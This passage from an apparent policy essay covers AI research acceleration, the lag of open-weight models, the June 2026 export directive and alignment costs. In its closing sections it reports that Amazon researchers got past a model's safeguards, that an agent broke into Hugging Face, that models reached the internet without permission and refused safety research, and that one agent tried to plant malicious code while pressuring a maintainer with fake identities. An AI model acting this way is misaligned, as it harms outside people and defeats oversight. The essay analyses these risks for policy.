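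*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration", and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which several of them helped to write. All of them now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI sometime in 2027 and outperform the best human team working without AI.

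The case for a feedback loop would be weaker if Anthropic sped up for some other reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested such a reason in November 2026, in the long-running comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Nobody credited AI researchers for that. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, which may reflect its later adoption of the same technique. On this account, each company has sped up once and need not do so again. METR's guess of 80 per cent rests partly on data that outsiders can't see, so outsiders have no good way to choose between the two explanations.

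### How much research AI does at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' effort in the research organisation first exceeded human labour in June, and by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday.

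The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how often that effort succeeds. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from $600 in August. The heaviest users used $23,000 worth a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

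The doubling of the success rate in seven months does not mean that research went twice as fast. An AI classifier judged the outcomes in the September figures, which exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the parts that AI does worst, and says that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear. The figures are consistent with research having sped up considerably while people still decide what to work on, but they don't show whether *r* is above or below 1.

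### Sudden scores and smooth indices

Benchmarks often make progress look more sudden than it is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve all the environments and the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

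Sudden jumps in AI test scores may arise partly because many tests give credit only when every step is correct. An AI that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step task 0.6 per cent of the time. If it improves to 97 per cent per step, it will complete the task 74 per cent of the time. Its skill at single steps could have risen steadily throughout. Defenders can still face a sudden increase in danger, since a cyberattack also fails until every step works.

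An index of many benchmarks smooths out such effects. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines them into a single scale, on which the best score rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024. In Epoch AI's data, the leading public models went up in small steps:

| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 |
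| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 |

That is 12 points in a year. No step is larger than about three and a half points, or three months of progress at the usual rate. Each score's uncertainty is larger than that, so a small jump would not be detectable in the index, but a jump worth a year or more of progress should be.

Since then the index has risen faster. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, a record 174. Scores rose about 15 points in the six and a half months between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly twice the earlier rate. This comparison is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as it adds benchmarks. The faster rise is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, which made Fable 5.2.

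The arrival of reasoning models was the closest thing to a general jump in recent years. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129 on the index, and o3-mini, which OpenAI released ten weeks later, scored 142. This gap overstates the change at the frontier because OpenAI had already introduced its first reasoning models in 2024. Even so, one training method moved a company's models by most of a year's progress and roughly doubled the index's rate of increase afterwards. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on separate measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

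Another measure, pretraining loss, shows a much sharper break. It is a model's average error at predicting text, which developers train it to do before they train it to reason or follow instructions. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since 2022 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

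The sevenfold change in speed may show OpenAI catching up with its own trend, rather than the kind of discontinuity that would threaten a distributed exit. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, with far more computing power than its last successful attempt had used.

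Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal to base limits on loss. METR has since offered a hypothesis for why the capability indices show no matching break, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. It suggests that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, so a model with a better start in pretraining may gain less from thinking at length.

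Smooth progress in public models would offer little reassurance if companies kept much stronger models to themselves. The evidence on this is thin. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared internal and public Anthropic models in METR's chart and found two pairs with the same date. The internal models were ahead by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the index, or about three weeks of progress at its current rate. The same chart is consistent with two explanations of Claude Mythos, the larger class of model that Anthropic introduced in spring 2026. Capability may already have been rising along a steeper line, or Mythos may have been a jump followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old slope. The chart has too few points to tell which is right. Individual skills can also jump when the index doesn't, as hacking ability seems to have done with the first Mythos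 model.

### What the pace leaves to defenders

Progress has been fairly smooth so far. No public model has yet been years ahead of the trend, and several developers made the largest known shift, to reasoning models. But progress has also sped up, which makes distributed exits less viable. A developer four months behind now trails by a factor of about 2.2 in the length of tasks its models can complete, compared with 1.5 at the old doubling time. For the same lag to produce a tenfold gap, the doubling time would have to fall to 1.2 months, making progress three times as fast as it is now.

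That still leaves some room between rivals of similar strength, but defences that take a fixed amount of calendar time are worse off. If a city needs two years to fit its buildings with air filters, AI time horizons grow about elevenfold over that period at a seven-month doubling time, and about a hundredfold at 3.6 months. The hundredfold growth happens even if no developer pulls ahead of the others. A slow takeoff in this sense therefore matters for defence as well as for the balance between AI powers.

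Two unknowns could change this assessment within a year. One is whether AI becomes good at research judgement, where METR and OpenAI both find it weak. If it stays weak, human decisions will continue to determine how fast research moves, and Naam's slower figures may prove more accurate. The other is the value of *r* once AI does most of the research. A company could learn this from its own experiments well before its rivals and the public, who would find out only when it published the data or released the model. Anthropic has already withheld the most informative evidence about its own acceleration.

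## Diffusion: how quickly others catch up and who can cut them off

A slow takeoff helps the rest of the world only if others obtain what the leader develops. Two delays describe how fast this happens. Rival lag is how long the second-strongest developer takes to match the strongest. Public lag is how long it takes for a capability that first appears at the frontier to become available to anyone, usually through open weights. When rival lag is short, it is harder for one developer to overpower the others. A short public lag means that hospitals, small states and criminals all get the capability soon after the leader does. One lag can grow while the other stays short. For example, if three equally strong companies all kept their models closed, rival lag would be zero and public lag would grow every month.

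Neither delay measures actual use. Someone who has downloaded a model still needs computing power, skilled staff and legal permission to run it. A country can also rely for years on an excellent model it doesn't possess, and can lose access to it in an evening.

### How close the leading laboratories are

The leading laboratories are nearly level on public measures, but a rival can still be clearly behind on other measures. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its capabilities index. When Epoch AI graded the two models by hand on tasks from its own work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

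In spring 2026, more companies were near the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, scored lower than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, also released in April, trailed models from OpenAI and Anthropic by about two months. Four American companies were therefore within the three-month gap that Kokotajlo said would make him feel better. The scores are too uncertain to rank the four reliably and can't show whether any of the systems shared human aims, which he also wanted.

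Public scores show when a capability was released, but the balance of power depends on when each company first had it. Suppose the leader's public models are g months ahead of the rival's, and the leader keeps each new model private for h₁ months and the rival for h₂ months. The rival's true lag is then g + h₁ − h₂. If two companies are tied in public, but one holds its models back for four months and the other for only one, the first is really three months ahead.

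Outsiders know little about these holding times. For Anthropic, dprkay's two pairs of models suggest about three weeks. Epoch AI's data list a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased, with no index score. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) recounts that the public heard about an unreleased OpenAI agent in July 2026 because it had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A tie on a public index is therefore good evidence that no company is years ahead, but weak evidence that none is several months ahead.

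### Estimates of public lag

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from two to ten months. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months, equivalent to 8 points on its index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and a forum analysis compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks.

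| Measure | Date | Public lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| METR time horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Progress Index, on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Progress Index, a month later | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Nine public benchmarks | Around spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Around spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

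Part of the difference comes from the end date used to measure the lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures from the first day a public closed model had matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind at its release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

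Figures from release days make open models look closer than they usually are, because on this measure the lag drops at each strong release and then grows by a day every day. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 in between, the lag averaged nearly five months over that period, climbing to about 195 days before K3.1 Pro reduced it to 64.

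Epoch AI's two figures, a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, are also hard to reconcile. At the index's usual 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points. Epoch AI's example of such a gap is the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Four months may therefore be an underestimate for early 2026. Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap, which Mozilla puts at five index points on 1 September.

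The choice of test matters even more. The forum analysis set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models trailed by roughly twice as long on benchmarks with private questions as on those with public ones. The obvious explanation is that developers of open models train on public test questions or tune their models to do well on them.

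Two biases may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting services to keep their questions secret, and these services sometimes serve a slightly faulty version. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests. Even so, defensive work resembles the private tests more than the public ones, because nobody publishes the answers in advance. The analysis seems to predate Kimi K3, so the gap may have narrowed since.

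The lag also varies by skill. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 led a ranking of models for writing website code when it came out. In professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63 per cent of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. Kimi K3 also trailed clearly at hacking, the skill that most affects whether a short public lag is dangerous.

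In Mozilla's fit, the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5, which suggests that open models are catching up. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. This projection is fragile because METR's latest doubling time for the frontier is 3.6 months, shorter than both of Mozilla's estimates, and the forum analysis found that the gap had been growing since January 2025.

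The short public lag depends on a few Chinese companies publishing their weights. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights and nobody took its place, public lag would be about six months instead of three.

### Why followers stay close

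Reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026.

Gains in training efficiency cannot by themselves explain why open models are so close. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an earlier model, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, followers would need about 28 months to make up an elevenfold difference, but Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 in less than six months.

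Some of the leaders' spending was probably inefficient. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used about 86 times as much computing power for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Followers also benefit from leaders' earlier work. One way is distillation, in which a follower pays for access to a stronger model, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This is far cheaper than discovering by trial and error which answers are good.

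*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October report in which Anthropic said others had tried to distill its Claude models on an industrial scale by sending large volumes of requests. Anthropic responded by stopping users from editing the conversation history in ways that could expose the model's reasoning, and by separating older models from newer ones more strictly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, and the report does not show how much of any rival's capability came from copying.

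Methods spread through publications and through people who change jobs. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a Google memo, leaked in 2023, that said AI companies had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop competitors from overtaking them. The history of reasoning models supports this view. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model 130 days later.

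These mechanisms work best when the leader releases its models. Nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs, and a rival that has never seen a capability may not know it is worth pursuing. If a company kept its strongest systems for its own research, rivals could fall much further behind than the past two years suggest.

### What holds followers back

Matching the leading developer's newest model keeps getting more expensive, though matching its older models gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At those rates, a developer that can afford 10% of the leader's training run this year could afford about 3% to 4% of next year's on the same budget. Projected costs for late-2027 models range from $1 billion to $3 billion each. A cluster of 100,000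 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

Very few places can meet these costs. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and American and Chinese developers made all of the fifty highest-ranked foundation models. Control is therefore much less distributed than a rivalry between six or eight companies suggests. If either government nationalised or merged its laboratories, the number of independent powers could fall to two even if the measured lag between models stayed the same.

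Since 2022, the United States has tried to lengthen China's lag by restricting exports of advanced chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is growing. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had used Nvidia chips in breach of the controls. Whether or not he was right, the controls did not prevent a near-frontier model, though they may have delayed it or made it more expensive.

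Laboratories can also lengthen public lag by withholding their models' weights. Meta pioneered large open-weight models, but it offers Muse Spark only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Alibaba, another leading publisher of open weights, has done the same with some of its strongest models. Other releases have moved toward open weights, including Amazon's release of Ergo.

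Beijing could also cut off the supply of Chinese models. Compliance Week notes that China has had rules for model releases since 2023 and would need few additional ones to control which models leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might cut off the supply if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

### From downloading a model to using it

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them takes 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips. Most people who use a model this large will rent it from a cloud company, which can keep logs, limit use and refuse customers. But because the weights are open, many companies can offer the same model, and customers can switch between them.

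Smaller models run on less hardware but are less capable. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. For many small organisations, the public lag that matters is the time until a capability fits on hardware they can afford, which is longer than any figure in the table above.

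Many people already use open models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often. The difficulties respondents named most often were the cost of infrastructure (27 per cent) and security and compliance (26 per cent), while only 17 per cent complained that the models were not good enough. Cheaper computing and better tools would help these users more than waiting for better weights would.

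### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to general customers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

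On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

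Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic rather than the platforms. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that they usually had no contractual remedy. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

The government's reasons remain disputed. The letter gave no details of the danger, and its text is not public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order withdrew the model worldwide over a capability available elsewhere. Another possible motive is fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it, but Tech Policy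 Press's account of this has only one source.

The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often.

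Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, quick notice of serious ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and computing power for testing. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Until then, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States had used export controls on AI chips but never on a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule to control the transfer across borders of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded it before its main obligations took effect. The June directive went further than that rule by treating a foreigner's use of a model running on a server as an export.

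Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI in this way. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on software tend to fail. American restrictions on strong encryption, for example, had collapsed by 2000 because the knowledge spread through research and open-source programs. But they add that controls can fail slowly, and that a country could suffer real harm during several months without access. For a distributed exit, this delay matters more than the eventual failure of controls, because defenders may not get the capability until after an attack.

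### Why Washington did not ban open weights

A month after the directive, the debate shifted to models that no American company controls. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The announcement alarmed Washington. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that officials there were already worried about how widely people abroad were adopting Chinese models.

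By 20 July the administration was considering ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the options included procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required a licence for American access to their technology.

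Much of the technology industry objected. A letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked for rules based on a model's capabilities and uses rather than on whether its weights are published. In another letter, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed the coalition's letter by 3 August. Many of the signatories build or sell products that depend on open models, so their support is unsurprising, but their motives don't affect whether the argument about defenders is correct.

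Anthropic did not sign. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever asking for a ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, open or closed, before release, because developers struggle to add guardrails to open weights or monitor how people use them. He also wanted the United States to slow China's development of AI.

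A ban would have been hard to enforce. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that people can download the weights and run them privately. A ban would also have left the models available to everyone outside the United States, including attackers. These objections are strongest against a total ban. Rules for government suppliers, large companies and cloud hosts are easier to enforce, and they could still prevent much legitimate use while doing little to stop criminals.

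On 4 August, officials told AI companies at a closed meeting that a new programme of safety tests would exempt open-weight models. The programme is voluntary, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the exemption covered Chinese models too. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the tests apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but that an open model might need testing later if there were a breakthrough in its capabilities.

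The US administration chose not to test open models and never imposed a ban. Mozilla writes that Washington "debated a ban and declined it", which makes the refusal sound more formal than it was. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, though it could still do so.

The American programme exempts open-weight models from testing before release, which is odd from a safety point of view. A government can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as happened in June, but it can't withdraw published weights, so the time before release is its best chance to test them. The exemption probably shortens public lag, but it also removes a check from which defenders might have learned what to prepare for.

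### Rented access and downloaded weights

Developers, cloud companies and the governments with authority over them can each cut off a customer who rents access to a model, but a customer who holds the weights can keep running them whatever happens to the supplier. CEPA sees this as one attraction of open models after the June episode, since no country can suddenly ban their use. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries may turn to Chinese models because the United States has shown it could withhold access at will.

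Downloading a model's weights secures access only to that version. A government can still forbid companies in its territory from using the weights, and the supplier can stop publishing new versions, which leaves the stored copy further behind the frontier each month. A country that stored Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 and received nothing afterwards would be about fifteen months behind the frontier a year later. At METR's current doubling time, the frontier's time horizons would by then be about 18 times as long as the stored model's.

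Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to build their own AI if their access to foreign systems can be revoked, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was an ally. But a navigation system remains useful for decades, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months, so governments would have to keep repeating the effort to stay independent in AI.

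### What other states can do

Only the United States and China seem to be on course to build their own frontier models. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since 2024, but it still relies on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them. About 70 per cent of national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The European Union plans centres with about 100,000 chips each, while one American site, xAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

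Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that other states secure the use of AI and leave frontier training to others. They give rough costs:

- Computing centres under national control, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a priority field would cost less than ten million.
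- Independent testing, and training people to run the systems, would cost tens of millions a year.

They also advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producing country, and to keep a stored copy of an open-weight model in reserve, with enough chips to run it. Operators should practise switching to it. Small states can share the cost of these facilities. They can also bargain for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies before another government cuts off access.

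This would have made the June withdrawal an inconvenience for most users. It would not make a small state the equal of a frontier developer, and the paper calls a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". Whether a trailing model is enough depends on the task. Sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first do not always need the best model. Finding a flaw before an attacker with the newest model does may well need one, and a state without a frontier developer still needs somebody else's permission to use it.

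## Whether every developer can afford alignment

Rivals that keep up with the leader add to safety only if they control the AI systems they build. A distributed exit therefore requires every developer near the frontier to be able to align its systems, including those with less money, fewer specialists and no lead that would give them extra time.

### Aligned to whom

An AI is aligned to its operator if it does what the person or organisation running it intends. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses the word in roughly this sense in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), to cover both acting as intended and respecting limits. An AI is aligned to humanity if it acts for the good of people in general, even when its operator wants something else. An AI that willingly helped a terrorist who was running it would be aligned to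 its operator but not to humanity.

This condition requires AI systems to be aligned with their operators. States and companies can defend themselves, deter one another and keep agreements only if their AI systems carry out their decisions. Buterin, whom Kokotajlo quotes, hopes that individuals too will run AI on their own machines that is explicitly loyal to them. Defences would then have to handle malicious operators, and obedient AI could help an operator seize power. Aligning AI to humanity would protect people better, but developers would first have to agree on what is good for everyone.

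### What makes up the tax

The alignment tax consists of delay, computing cost, lost performance and the demand for scarce expertise. Delay is the easiest to see. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting more of its staff use a new model as an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research infrastructure after a security incident, "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026).

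The computing cost of alignment includes extra training and checking what models have done. To look for cases where its models had reached the internet without permission, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

Performance suffers when a cautious model refuses useful work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of four frontier models sabotaging safety research, but two of the models often refused to take part in it. Chaos Labs' *From "Sandboxed" Evals to Production Exploits* describes a more serious refusal. When Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems, the guardrails on frontier models blocked its requests, so it ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 instead. A developer that wanted only operator alignment could leave out those guardrails, which exist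 to stop malicious users, and avoid this part of the performance loss.

Alignment expertise is harder to buy than chips, so a small developer willing to pay for it may find nobody to hire. Anthropic's investigators read models' written reasoning, reran the models from different points in an incident and examined their internal activity. Few organisations employ people who can do all three. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the methods for protecting open-weight models as early-stage and technically demanding.

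### When a developer pays

All these costs can be expressed in months of lost progress. Let A be the total tax, G the developer's lead over its nearest less careful rival, and M the smallest lead it insists on keeping. A developer under competition pays only if

A < G − M.

A company that is three months ahead and wants to stay at least one month ahead can afford a tax of two months. The conversion into months depends on the type of cost:

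- A month of extra testing before release costs one month.
- If alignment takes a tenth of a developer's research capacity and progress slows in proportion, a year of this costs 1.2 months.
- If the aligned version of a model has a time horizon a fraction *f* as long as the unaligned version's, the loss is T × log₂(1/*f*) months, where T is the doubling time. At T = 3.6 months, a horizon 20 per cent shorter costs about 1.2 months.

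Together these come to about 3.4 months, which would use up the whole lead of a company three months ahead. The inputs are invented, but none is extreme.

For a developer that is already behind, G is negative and no positive tax satisfies the inequality. Competition alone will lead it to do only the alignment work that makes up for the time it takes. It may still do more because its owners care about safety or its government insists. If its rival also faces a tax, only the difference between the two taxes affects their relative position, so a rule that delayed every developer by two months would leave their order unchanged. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown partly because safety research needs the time.

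In the timing model of attack and defence, the alignment tax adds to a rival's lag. If a rival survives only when it is less than six months behind, a careful rival that starts three months behind loses its protection once alignment delays it by three months or more.

### Kokotajlo's three months

Kokotajlo expects that alignment would set a careful company back by more than three months during the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. The world's strongest systems would then belong to companies that had skipped the work. He thinks misalignment may be tolerable in weaker systems, but not in the strongest ones.

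He gives no calculation for the three months, and his goal may be more demanding than this condition requires, since he wants the strongest systems to be "aligned/virtuous" and not merely obedient. But his argument gets stronger as progress speeds up. A three-month delay gives the careless company a time horizon 1.8 times as long as the careful one's at today's doubling time, and eight times as long if horizons double every month. The ratio would stay constant only if AI sped up alignment work as much as everything else.

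A developer may also do too little alignment work because it thinks it has already done enough. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company wrongly believes it has solved alignment, so it doesn't slow down. Kokotajlo adds that academics or minor companies might discover how to align a human-level system a year later, when it would be too late. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, replied that people's ability to evaluate alignment may matter more than their ability to produce it. A company that can't tell whether its system is aligned doesn't know how much more work it needs to do, and competition gives it a reason to stop at the first encouraging test.

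### Why alignment might be cheap

Developers may not have to align a superintelligence by themselves, because they could first align systems of roughly human ability and use those to work on the next ones. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes three ways of doing this. Developers could limit what a system aims at, for example by training it to write the code a particular person would write instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. They could have AI systems check one another and reward the auditors for finding faults. Or they could learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to detect deception. Karnofsky thought a basic form of this had about an even chance of succeeding if developers had less than a decade to work on it.

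These methods also have drawbacks. Karnofsky expected systems without limits to eventually be more powerful, so limits reduce performance. An AI that can do alignment research can probably also make AI more capable, so its owner has to choose between the two uses. He thought the hopes looked much better if developers were cautious than if they raced, and that methods which work near human level might fail, without any visible sign, on much stronger systems. His essay gives reason to expect a low alignment tax for some period around human level, but a distributed exit needs the tax to stay manageable after that as well.

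Copying could make alignment less work for every developer except the first. If one company takes six months to find a method and others need one month to apply it, alignment delays the others by only one month. Some of this sharing already happens. Anthropic published the full transcript of one of its most serious incidents so that others could study it, and reported that more alignment training reduced one of the faults involved. But a company has reason to keep a method secret if it also improves the product, and a method that works on Claude may need a lot of adjustment before it works on a differently trained model. Copying also requires that someone find a solution first, and Anthropic looked for a single root cause of that fault without finding one.

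Few customers want an agent that ignores instructions, so developers also have a commercial reason to make models obedient. Some kinds of alignment may even earn developers more than they cost. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot warns users that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises them to state explicit limits. A model that needed no such warning would be easier to sell.

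But customers pay for behaviour they can see. They have little reason to pay for good conduct in rare situations where the victim is a stranger, or in laboratory tests they never hear about. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in such tests.

### What the best-funded developers have achieved

In July 2026, UK AISI ran two cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

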